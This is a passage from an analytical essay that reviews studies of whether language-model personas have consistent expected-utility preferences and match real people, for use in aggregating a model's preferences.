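| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
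| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised scores at every model size, and the smallest model with reasoning outscored the largest without it. Larger models did not always score higher, since the full model scored below Mini in both columns.

The measure is strict because it counts a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 as a failure, just like a complete reversal. It is lenient in one respect, since a model that always picks the same side of a lopsided comparison passes. The percentages are therefore not error rates for single choices. But a clear reversal does violate transitivity, because the model prefers A to B and an improved A to A, yet prefers B to the improved A.

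These failures are compatible with a cycle rate below 1%, because that rate depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility. Suppose a model's noise follows the Thurstonian formula with equal variances, and the model chooses the best of three outcomes over the middle one, and the middle one over the worst, 95% of the time. The chance of a cycle is then about 0.3%. If the three outcomes are equally good, the chance is 25%. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes both a kayak and an asteroid impact are usually far apart. A panel that ranks three local projects, or three answers to the same question, compares much closer options, so the results of Ajayi and colleagues are the more relevant warning.

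### All four axioms

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied these axioms. Models scored consistently higher with reasoning switched on, across families and sizes. Models without reasoning often failed basic requirements, and Tak and colleagues warn against using them for economic decisions.

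Continuity is hard to test with a questionnaire because, as Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality*, continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. A model that refuses a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in exchange for a clinic might still accept a one-in-a-billion chance, and no finite series of refusals proves that it never would.

Tak and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. When it chose between a sure sum and a gamble with stated odds, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected payoff became larger. Its utility was nearly linear in money, and it weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities. These choices satisfy the expected-utility axioms, but they also suggest that the model computes the expected payoff and picks the larger amount. If every persona in a panel did this, they would all be risk-neutral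 about money, and their vNM utilities would not reflect the differences in caution among the people they represent.

The model also departed from expected utility in choices that required no such calculation. It was strongly ambiguity averse, preferring a bet with known 50–50 odds to one with unknown odds and the same prize. It also set a lower price for an object when selling it than when buying it, so its valuation of the object was inconsistent.

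Tak and colleagues induced emotions in Qwen3-4B either by instructing it to act as though it felt them or by adding a steering vector to its internal activations. Both methods modestly lowered its score for compliance with the axioms, and stronger steering lowered it more. The instructions had a much larger effect on its attitude to risk. When told to act afraid, the model refused almost every gamble, and when told to act angry, it accepted gambles with a lower expected payoff than the sure sum.

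One of their transcripts shows how such a prompt can interfere with even a simple preference. They told the larger model, Qwen3-8B, to act angry and offered it \$20 or \$30. It reasoned that an angry person might not care about the choice, and answered that it was indifferent. With no emotion in the prompt, it reasoned that an AI can't receive money and should therefore be indifferent, but chose the \$30. In both cases the model was guessing what kind of answer the question called for, and a persona prompt encourages the same guesswork.

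### Stable rankings with unstable strengths

The portfolio experiment gives more favourable results for models without reasoning. All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested answered immediately with a single letter, and they consistently favoured portfolios with higher returns and lower risk. Eleven scored at least 0.957 out of 1 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The table shows five of the models.

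| Model | Transitivity | Stability when a third option appears | Scale $\kappa$ | Risk aversion $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |

The weak results are in the stability column. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. The third portfolio should be irrelevant, so adding it should not change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. A score of 1 means the odds don't change, and 0.5 means they change by a factor of three. Gemma 4's score corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15.

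Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from the independence axiom of expected utility, which Buchanan and Foster don't test, and from the condition on group rankings that Mongin takes from Arrow under the same name. A model's rankings of lotteries can satisfy the independence axiom even if its odds of choosing one option over another change with the other options offered.

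For example, suppose a model chooses portfolio A over portfolio B 90% of the time. When a third portfolio is added, it chooses A in only 60% of the cases where it picks A or B. It still ranks A above B, so a test of its ranking would not detect the change. But the utility difference estimated by a Bradley–Terry fit falls from 2.2 to 0.4. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable while the strength of their preferences is not. This is a greater problem for a mean-utility target than for a vote share, because the mean depends on those strengths.

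The last two columns separate noise from attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return $m$ and standard deviation $s$ has the value

$$V=m-\beta(s^2+m^2)$$

$V$ is the expected value of the utility function $x-\beta x^2$, where $x$ is the return and a larger $\beta$ means more caution. The scale $\kappa$ is how much the log odds of choosing a portfolio rise when its advantage in $V$ grows by one. All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees. The estimates imply that Qwen 3 (8B) would choose a portfolio with a mean return of 10% and a standard deviation of 35% over one with a mean return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, while Ministral 3 would choose the safer one.

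Gemma 4's $\kappa$ is nearly forty times that of Llama 3.1 (8B). If a researcher averaged the two models' fitted utilities in raw log odds, the same difference in $V$ would count almost forty times as much for Gemma 4 as for Llama, only because Gemma 4 answers more decisively. Personas in a panel usually share one underlying model, but a prompt can make that model answer more or less decisively, so the personas' utility scales could differ too.

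Robustness checks based on correlation can miss changes in the scale of a persona's utilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they changed the language, the wording or the option labels, with correlations above 0.99 across different levels of sampling randomness. But doubling all of a persona's utilities doubles its weight in an average, even though the correlation between the old and new utilities is exactly 1.

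### One model, two verdicts

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) studied how Gemma-2-9B chose between gambles that paid \$0, \$50 or \$100. The model chose between two gambles at a time, and the researchers replaced the one it rejected with a random new gamble. After 3,000 choices, they used the chosen gambles to map the model's preferences across all possible odds of the three payoffs.

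Expected utility theory predicts that lines joining equally good gambles on this map are straight and parallel. Suppose \$0 has a utility of 0, \$50 has a utility of 0.6 and \$100 has a utility of 1. Then a 10-point rise in the chance of \$50 exactly offsets a 6-point fall in the chance of \$100, whatever the starting odds. In cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities, the lines fan out instead. Zhu and colleagues found that neither pattern captured Gemma's preferences, even qualitatively.

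The comparison of the maps was made by eye and used a single set of parameters for prospect theory, so a different version of that theory might fit better. The case against expected utility is stronger, because under that theory the lines must be straight and parallel whatever the utilities are. Even so, noise and smoothing could distort the map.

Buchanan and Foster tested the same Gemma model on portfolios, and there it looked much more like an expected-utility maximiser. It scored 0.986 for transitivity, and their formula explained 91% of the variation in its preferences. But each portfolio's return and risk were already summarised in two numbers, and any fixed way of trading one off against the other produces a transitive ranking. A three-prize gamble requires the model to combine the probabilities and prizes itself. Good performance with summaries doesn't show that a model handles probabilities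 correctly, and only its handling of probabilities bears on the independence axiom.

The task also helps explain why Tak and colleagues found widespread failures without reasoning while Buchanan and Foster found few. Wording matters too. A more neutral version of the portfolio prompt lowered the transitivity score of Qwen 3 (8B) from 0.957 to 0.901. The studies also cover different generations of models. The most capable models Mazeika and colleagues tested date from 2024, while Ajayi and colleagues tested newer models against a much stricter criterion. The most consistent finding is that reasoning helps, which both Ajayi and colleagues and Tak and colleagues report.

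### Training models toward the axioms

If a model violates the axioms, a developer could try to train the violations away. Andrews proposes a method that needs no human labels. The developer gives the model generated choice problems and penalises it according to how inconsistent its answers are.

If a model buys basket X when it could have afforded basket Y, and later buys Y when X would have cost strictly less, no utility function in which more is better can explain both purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases contains no such contradiction, directly or through a chain of comparisons, then some utility function explains all of them. One way to measure inconsistency is by how much the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappear.

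For choices under uncertainty, Andrews uses a similar result by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The language model divides a budget among claims that pay out in different circumstances, such as rain or sunshine. The test checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function that does not favour risk can explain all its purchases. The test covers only money payoffs, and Andrews found no case of anyone applying it to language models.

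Andrews describes how to compute the penalties but reports no training run. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) toward a particular utility function, not toward consistency in general, until its choice odds matched a chosen level of risk aversion. When the target for $\beta$ was 0.0045, the estimate from the model's choices on new portfolios was 0.00456. The model also became nearly neutral between identical portfolios. But its transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.958, so training for one property can slightly damage another.

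Training of this kind could make the individual premise true of the personas in a panel without making the panel more informative. Andrews stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom with a terrible utility function. A nurse persona could pass every consistency test and still misrepresent what nurses want. Real people also violate the axioms, so a perfectly consistent persona would differ from the person it represents in at least that respect.

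### From a model to its personas

Andrews recommends checking consistency within one fixed role at a time, because there is no reason to expect different roles to agree. Mazeika and colleagues tested the coherence of models with no profile in the prompt, not of the members of the simulated citizen assembly. A model that is consistent without a profile may not be consistent when it simulates a member.

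A model given a profile may rely on different traits for different questions. If the prompt describes a retired nurse, aged 71, with a low income, the model might choose the clinic over the park because of her occupation. It might then choose the park over the bus line because someone her age would want a quiet place to walk, and the bus line over the clinic because someone on a low income needs cheap transport. Each answer is plausible, but together they form a cycle. The same model might rank the three projects consistently with no profile, or with any one of those traits alone.

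Prompts change the fitted utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model play American politicians, the simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and 0.13 with Donald Trump's. These correlations show that the personas have different preferences, but not whether any of them ranks lotteries consistently.

The evidence on how roles affect consistency is mixed. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that the consistency of GPT's budget choices held up under different age and gender settings but depended on the wording of the problem. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as economist or biotechnology expert substantially reduced consistency in this kind of test. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), by contrast, telling twelve models to act as rational investors raised the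 share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 played people in different economic circumstances in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), its risk scores did not predict its bets in the way consistency would require.

A designer therefore has to test the personas themselves with lotteries. The questions should include choices between close options, because models fail most often on those. Ajayi and colleagues needed about 420,000 answers per model, so a full test of a panel of 200 personas would need about 84 million. Testing a random sample of the personas would require far fewer.

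Testing only the panel's combined answers would not show whether each persona is consistent. One persona's inconsistencies can cancel another's in an average, and majority votes can form a cycle even when every persona is consistent, as happens with the town's three personas.

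## Comparisons of simulated personas with real people

The Pareto premise is persuasive because following it means respecting preferences that everyone shares. If every resident of a town prefers a clinic to a park, ranking the park higher would mean overruling all of them. Agreement among simulated personas matters only as evidence that the people they represent would agree too.

This evidence is weaker than the size of a panel suggests, because one language model usually produces all the answers. Suppose persona $i$'s utility for outcome $x$ is

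$$\hat u_i(x)=u_i(x)+b(x)+e_i(x)$$

where $u_i(x)$ is the utility of the person it represents, $b(x)$ is an error that every persona shares because they run on the same model, and $e_i(x)$ is an error specific to that persona. If the specific errors are independent, they tend to cancel out in a large panel. The shared error stays the same however many personas a researcher adds.

A shared error can also create unanimity. Suppose that for three people, the utility of the clinic minus the utility of the park is 0.6, 0.7 and −1. If the model's shared error adds 1.2 to each difference, the personas' differences are 1.8, 1.9 and 0.2. All three personas then prefer the clinic, so an aggregate that follows their unanimous preference must rank the clinic above the park, even though the third person strongly prefers the park.

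In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 640 Korean personas whether family policy should give priority to flexible work for parents or to a higher cap on parental-leave benefits. All of them chose flexible work, compared with 61% of respondents in a national survey. The model, GPT-6-sol, also chose flexible work every time when the prompt contained no persona, so the personas' unanimity reflects the model's default answer and is very little evidence of what Koreans prefer.

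### Choices among gambles

Studies of risky choice are the most direct test of a persona's vNM utilities. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, used surveys from four cities in which people had made nine or ten choices between lotteries. For each respondent, they prompted GPT-4o and o1-mini to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education, income and city. They then estimated caution with the utility function

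$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

where $x$ is a sum of money, $r=0$ means neutrality about risk, and a higher $r$ means more caution.

| City | Respondents | $r$, people | $r$, GPT-4o personas | $r$, o1-mini personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

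The gaps are large in practical terms. One Sydney lottery paid 0.5 or 20 units of money with equal probability, an average of 10.25. Someone with the respondents' average $r$ would accept about 7.3 for certain instead, while a GPT-4o persona with the personas' average $r$ would accept about 1.7. On a scale where 0.5 has a utility of 0 and 20 has a utility of 1, receiving 8 for certain has a utility of 0.53 for the person and 0.87 for the persona. A panel of such personas would overrate middling outcomes and shift a target based on mean utility toward compromises.

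No single correction for excess caution would work, because the o1-mini personas were less cautious than real people in Hong Kong but more cautious than real people everywhere else. When Song and colleagues switched the prompt for the Nanjing personas from English to Chinese, GPT-4o's estimate rose from 0.357 to 0.951, much further from the human value of 0.130.

The study compares groups more than individuals, because Song and colleagues let $r$ vary only with age, gender, education and income. Two respondents with the same demographics get the same estimate, even if one is much more willing to take risks. The Dhaka sample also consisted entirely of male taxi drivers, so there was little variation for a persona to reproduce.

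Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether a persona's description affects its gambles. They used a language model to write 400 personas, half men and half women, with ages spread evenly from 20 to 60. Two small models, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, then did three tasks for each persona. The table gives Llama's results.

| Task | Men | Women |
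|---|---|---|
| Described as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% |
| Amount invested in shares, out of \$10 | \$6.33 | \$5.11 |
| Curvature for gains, from gambles | 1.218 | 1.219 |
| Loss aversion, from gambles | 0.516 | 0.491 |

When Liu and colleagues asked for a label, the model labelled nearly all the female personas cautious, but the gender difference disappeared when it chose between gambles and sure sums. Neither gender nor age significantly affected the fitted parameters in either model. Llama's loss aversion was below 1, which means that losses counted for less than equal gains, whereas the standard estimate for people is 2.25.

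This pattern is discouraging for a researcher who assigns vNM utilities to personas, because the profile changes what the model writes about a person's attitude to risk but barely changes the choices from which the utilities are derived. The models were small, however, and the prompt stated each gamble's expected value, which may have pulled all the personas toward the same answer. *More Than Just Style* (2026) shows how strong this influence can be. Its prompts gave models contrasting personality settings, then added expected payoffs to the gambles without changing the prizes or odds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition changed 82.5% of choices under one setting and 50.0% under the other. Stating the expected payoffs adds no information beyond the prizes and odds, so it shouldn't change a persona's utilities.

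Personality descriptions affect a model's responses to gambles more than demographics do. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) asked GPT-4o for the smallest sum it would accept instead of each gamble. Without a persona, its answers were almost exactly the gambles' expected values. The prompt then assigned it different levels of each of the "Big Five" personality traits. Openness to experience had a correlation of 0.63 with risk-taking over gains, and studies of people also find a positive relationship. But no prompt made GPT-4o risk-seeking over gains, and in GPT-4-Turbo higher openness went with less risk-taking.

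A panel built this way could rank personas correctly from cautious to bold and still give each the wrong utilities. The mean depends on how cautious each persona is as well as on the ranking, and with GPT-4-Turbo the ranking would be wrong too.

GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral in this experiment but very cautious when simulating a resident of Sydney. The personas may explain part of the difference, but the questions differed too. In the personality experiment, the model had to name a sum of money and was told to think step by step, whereas Song and colleagues only asked it to choose between two options. Until someone separates these effects, we can't tell how much of a persona's vNM utility is due to how the question was asked.

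Leaving out personas doesn't solve the problem, because copies of one model vary too little. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports that, in a foraging task with a simulated predator, risk preference had a standard deviation of 0.19 across unprompted copies of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.33 across people. The researchers added personas for this reason.

### Surveys, elections and the amount of detail

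A natural response to inaccurate personas is to describe them in more detail. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens when a language model writes the detail. They generated about a million personas for the 50 states with six models, in four types:

- age, sex, race and state, sampled from census data with no model involved
- the same, plus attributes such as income and occupation that a model chose from fixed categories
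- the same, plus a model's own entries for subjective attributes such as political views and hobbies
- a free-form description that a model wrote from the census facts

In simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, the personas with only census facts came closest to the real results. The simulated vote moved left as models wrote more of the persona. With Llama 3.1 70B and free-form descriptions, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The same shift appeared outside politics, where the more detailed personas favoured expensive green cars over cheaper ordinary ones and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

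When a model fills in a persona's life story, it apparently picks attributes that are more positive and more progressive than average. Every later answer builds on those attributes, so a panel of personas can match the census on age, sex, race and state and still misrepresent the population.

Jang and colleagues varied the amount of persona information in their Korean study too. On eight policy questions, GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the national surveys by an average of 41 percentage points without a persona, 30 points with four demographic facts and 31 points with a full narrative profile. Adding the narrative could change an answer substantially without making it more accurate. For example, the share of simulated answers that put renewable energy ahead of recycling technology was 76% with demographics alone and 12% with the narrative, compared with 51% among real people.

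The personas did no better at reproducing differences between groups. When one group of people favoured a position more than another group, the personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Giving under-represented groups more weight therefore couldn't correct the panel, and when Jang and colleagues reweighted the personas to match the population, the results barely changed.

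The personas also lacked variety within groups. Two respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, while two personas matched on the same traits did so 46% to 47% of the time. Few personas therefore represent the 39% of people who preferred higher leave benefits, however carefully the researcher balances the sample.

The gap was just as wide with the original questionnaire, which gave the human respondents longer lists of options, so the two-option format does not seem to explain it. Five other models differed from the surveys by 23 to 31 points, and none of them matched the direction of group differences in more than half of the comparisons. Jang and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning switched off, so they did not test whether reasoning, which makes models' choices more consistent, also makes personas more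 accurate.

### A real deliberative poll

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, a panel of citizens studies and discusses a question before giving an opinion. Jang and colleagues built 498 personas from the survey records of actual respondents, giving each persona the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. They put the personas through a shortened version of the poll using six models. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

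| Stage | Real panel | Personas, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After reading both sides' arguments | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

Before the personas received any information, the choice of model affected their views more than anything in their profiles did. With the same 498 profiles, one model produced a large majority for stopping construction and another produced an even larger majority for resuming it. After discussion, all six models produced a majority for stopping, the opposite of the real panel's conclusion, so combining several of them in one panel would not have corrected the error.

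All six models gave the correct outcome of the poll when Jang and colleagues asked directly, without a persona, so they had this information. The profiles were also of some use. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models usually identified the group more in favour, although their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

The personas' real counterparts spent three days with experts and moderators, so the final comparison is a demanding test. The comparison in the first row of the table is fairer because both the people and the personas were only answering a survey. Five of the six models differed significantly from the panel in that comparison.

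### Too little variety, or too much

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) measured variety in simulated citizens' assemblies. Groups of five copies of a model rated arguments and ranked policies on 12 topics that real assemblies had debated. Variety, measured as the average distance between two members' full sets of answers, was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for the models, which had no personas. Mixing models from different companies raised it only to about 9.5.

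Flechtner then built personas from real participants' answers. For each topic, an algorithm sorted the participants into five clusters, and a prompt described the considerations that defined each cluster. Variety rose to 27.7, well above the human level, probably because each persona got the most distinctive views of its cluster, whereas actual members hold a mixture of distinctive and ordinary ones.

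That result is a reason for caution about making personas more extreme to fix a panel that is too uniform. A uniform panel agrees where real people don't, but if the personas vary too much, they disagree where real people agree, and the Pareto premise then places no constraint on the aggregate where it should.

The personas also changed their minds differently from people. In real assemblies, participants' policy rankings converged more than their views on the underlying considerations, whereas the personas' views on the considerations converged and their rankings did not. This was a pilot with 60 discussions on three topics, so the pattern may not hold in general, but it does not support the idea that personas based on people's real answers will also reason like those people.

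### Whether a persona keeps its views

A persona can have a utility function only if its preferences persist from one question to the next. In the simulated debates of Jang and colleagues, 35% to 50% of personas changed sides over three rounds. Groups ended up with nearly the same positions when each persona saw only its own earlier remarks, so persuasion explains little of this movement. Asking the same question again changed 16% of answers, with a range of 5% to 30% across models.

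The text in the model's context strongly affects whether a persona changes its position. A one-line reminder of the persona's starting position sharply reduced the number of changes. When Jang and colleagues presented an argument against the persona's view as something the persona had said earlier, the persona switched sides 81% to 93% of the time.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, studied how simulated personas become inconsistent in longer conversations. A simulated patient with depression, for example, may become cheerful after a single exchange. A second language model scored whether each persona's remarks fitted its description, whether they contradicted its earlier remarks, and whether it would still answer questions about its beliefs in the same way. Training with these scores as rewards reduced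 inconsistency by more than 55%.

This training makes a persona more faithful to its prompt. Because the score uses no real person's answers, the training can't make the prompt describe a person more accurately, and even a perfectly consistent persona could keep giving answers that the person wouldn't give.

Researchers can avoid conversational drift by asking each question in a new prompt, but unstable answers still affect the fitted utilities. If each persona chooses between two options with a fixed probability, one whose answer changes between two askings 5% of the time has a Bradley–Terry utility gap of about 3.6 between the options, compared with about 1.5 for one whose answer changes 30% of the time. In a plain average, the steadier persona would have more than twice the influence.

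### Digital twins

Digital twins, each built from one person's answers to a long questionnaire, are the personas with the best chance of matching individuals. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the main public dataset for making them. In the study, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences, and later answered some of them again. On questions held out from the prompt, the twins scored 71.7% for accuracy, compared with 81.7% for people's repeat answers measured against their earlier ones.

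Toubia and colleagues describe the twins' score as 88% of the human benchmark. However, random answers score 59.2%, because a guess on a rating scale is rarely far off. The twins' score covers 56% of the gap between random answers and the human benchmark.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. They compared each person with a digital twin and with simpler personas.

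| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full questionnaire | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, which was not statistically significant. The answers helped the model distinguish between people, as the higher correlation shows, but a correlation of 0.197 is still weak. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall.

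The twins also varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was 0.175 from the answer the model gave without personal information and 0.252 from the answer of the person it represented. Peng and colleagues conclude that the underlying model still dominates the answers.

The twins' mean also differed from the human mean, by 0.352 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues compare with the error from surveying about ten randomly chosen people. Adding more twins wouldn't reduce this error, because it comes from a shared bias. This may be the study's most important result for estimating mean utility, since it suggests that a panel of 2,000 twins can be about as informative as a very small sample of people.

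The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Weighting the personas equally therefore doesn't weight the people equally, because the average reflects some people's actual preferences better than others'.

The twins' answers about risk were especially uniform. Toubia and colleagues included the Allais problem, a test of the independence axiom. People tend to choose differently in its two versions, although the axiom requires the same choice in both. The human respondents were split and violated the axiom in the usual way, while every twin chose the safer option in both versions. In another question, a vaccine with a 5% risk of death protected against a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it. About 45% of the human respondents refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins.

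This complicates the argument from Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem's premise about individuals requires consistent choices among lotteries, and the twins were consistent in the Allais problem only by giving an answer that many of the people they represented rejected. The premise could still be defended if the twins show what people would choose on reflection, but neither study asked people whether they agreed with their twins after thinking the problem through.

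### Questions that no human panel would finish

The best argument for personas is that measuring real people's utilities is impossible at scale. Suppose a researcher wants one person's vNM utilities for 500 outcomes. For each outcome except the best and the worst, the researcher must find a gamble between those two that the person values equally. If the person never makes a mistake, seven choices narrow the gamble's probability to within one percentage point, so 498 outcomes require 3,486 choices.

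Twin-2K-500 participants took about 15 seconds per question. At that speed, the choices would take more than 14 hours, even without repeats to measure noise. The actual questionnaire took under two and a half hours and paid \$37, but 451 of the 2,509 people who completed its first part dropped out. It contained only three questions on risk aversion. A persona can answer thousands of lottery questions without tiring, and a researcher can reword and reorder them without the persona remembering earlier versions.

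Without personas, a researcher would have to fit a formula to a few answers, as Song and colleagues did with nine or ten lotteries. That works tolerably for sums of money, because a single number can describe how cautious a person is. No such formula covers clinics, parks and asteroid impacts, whereas a persona's answers at least depend on what the outcomes are.

However, asking more questions reduces only the random noise in the estimate of $\hat u_i$, not the shared error $b(x)$, so a researcher could measure the wrong utilities very precisely. Finding that error requires asking real people at least some of the same questions.

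Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, examined how much digital twins can improve an estimate made from a small human sample. The researcher measures the twins' average error on the people sampled and subtracts it from the average of a larger set of twins. This removes the bias in the mean. The gain in precision depends on the twins' correlation $\rho$ with the people, and at best the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction $\rho^2$. With the average correlation of 0.20 found by Peng and colleagues, 100 people and an unlimited supply of twins would give an estimate about as precise as one from 104 people alone.

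### What accurate averages leave out

Wang and colleagues also showed that twins can approximate an average effect without predicting individuals' answers. They compared effects in people and twins across 12 behavioural experiments from Twin-2K-500. One experiment described the same choice in terms of either gains or losses. The change of wording had an effect of 0.761 standard deviations in people and 0.941 in twins, but among participants who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was only 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

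If we randomly reassigned a perfect set of answers to the wrong people, every average would stay the same, but we could learn nothing about a person from the answer attached to them.

If the average utility of each outcome were correct and in comparable units, it wouldn't matter to a plain mean which persona had contributed which number. But the studies that validate personas mostly compare average answers, which don't determine average utilities. If 60% of answers favour the clinic over the park, everyone might mildly prefer the clinic and pick it six times out of ten, or 60% of people might always pick it and 40% never do. In the first case the town is unanimous, so the Pareto premise applies. In the second, people disagree, so the premise doesn't rank the two options, and the decision depends on how much each side cares.

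Putting utilities in comparable units raises the same difficulty. Relative utilitarianism, for example, rescales each person's utilities using their best and worst outcomes. If personas give answers that belong to the wrong people, each persona's range mixes several people's answers, and the rescaled average changes even though every average was correct before rescaling.

A researcher could test simulated twins by giving them and the few hundred people they represent the same lotteries, with repeats. The repeats would show how well each person's choices predict their later ones, which limits how accurately a twin can predict them. If the twins' choices also tracked differences between people with the same demographics, the twins' vNM utilities would contain information about individuals.

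## What two persona-panel pipelines compute

Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model on the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Aouad and colleagues averaged the utilities of 200 digital twins and tested ways to recover that average from choices. Both projects used persona panels to decide what a model should prefer, but only Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to support what they computed.

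### The simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues took 373 outcomes, which form 69,378 pairs, and turned a sample of the pairs into 12,746 questions. For each question they drew six census profiles and had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B vote once as each persona. Each outcome's share of the votes became its training target. If four of the six personas chose a carbon tax over a government shutdown, the target for the tax was 4/6, or about 0.67.

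They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 10,196 of the questions. If $p$ is the vote share of the first outcome and $P$ is the model's probability of choosing it, training minimises

$$-p\log P-(1-p)\log(1-P)$$

This is lowest when $P=p$, so the model should learn to choose the tax about two-thirds of the time. A second term penalises changes in the model's internal activations on ordinary text, so that the model keeps its general abilities.

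On the remaining 2,550 questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. These questions mostly test new pairs of familiar outcomes, because the average outcome appears in about 55 training questions. Mazeika and colleagues also found visibly less political bias after training, which they take as evidence that the effect generalises. In open-ended answers, the model picked its own highest-utility outcome 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training.

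Six votes are a small sample. If 60% of all possible personas would choose the tax, a group of six will favour the tax 54% of the time, split evenly 28% of the time and favour the shutdown 18% of the time. Training can smooth out some of this noise because the same outcomes recur, but the test compares the model with a single group of six on each question. Even when 80% of personas favour an outcome, a group of six produces a majority for it only 90% of the time. The model's score of 90.6% therefore suggests that on many of the questions, more than 80% of personas favoured the same outcome.

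The instructions to the personas probably affected the votes too. Mazeika and colleagues instructed Democratic personas not to assume far-left ideologies and Republican personas not to assume moderate ones, which pushes the Democrats toward the centre and the Republicans away from it. They also assigned the two parties with equal probability, regardless of a persona's state or occupation, and included no independents. Each of these choices can shift a vote share as much as explicitly changing the weights.

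### One vote per persona

Because the researchers draw new personas for every question, a typical persona votes only once. A single choice of the tax over the shutdown fits countless utility functions and can't violate any of the expected-utility axioms. This design therefore can't test Harsanyi's premise that each individual satisfies those axioms, and it provides no individual utilities to average. The vote share is an average of ones and zeros, so it shows how many personas favour the tax but not how much they care.

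Mazeika and colleagues cite Harsanyi's 1955 article only as background on utility functions. They justify the assembly by appealing to deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss a question before deciding it, but their simulated citizens vote without discussion.

A model that matched the vote shares perfectly could violate the collective premise. In the town example, it would reproduce the cycle in the majority votes, choosing each majority's preferred project 67% of the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry score to its answers would remove the cycle by giving all three projects the same score, even though the clinic has the highest mean utility.

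Vote shares can also lead a model to contradict a unanimous panel, as the expected median did in the earlier example with outcomes A, B, C and D. D beats each of the others by two votes to one. A model that adopts these majority preferences and satisfies independence must therefore prefer D to the lottery over A, B and C, even though every persona prefers the lottery.

The assembly cast 76,476 votes. With the same number, the researchers could have put about 3,800 questions to each of 20 fixed personas, and each persona would have compared each outcome about 20 times on average. That would be enough to fit a rough utility function to each persona, although 20 people are a poor sample of the United States. The utilities would still not be vNM utilities unless some of the questions involved lotteries.

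### A majority with little at stake

Counting votes differs most from averaging utilities when the smaller side has more at stake. In the earlier example adapted from Aouad and colleagues, 30% of users lost 10 from an option, but a much smaller loss is enough. If 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 3, the mean utility is

$$0.7\times1-0.3\times3=-0.2$$

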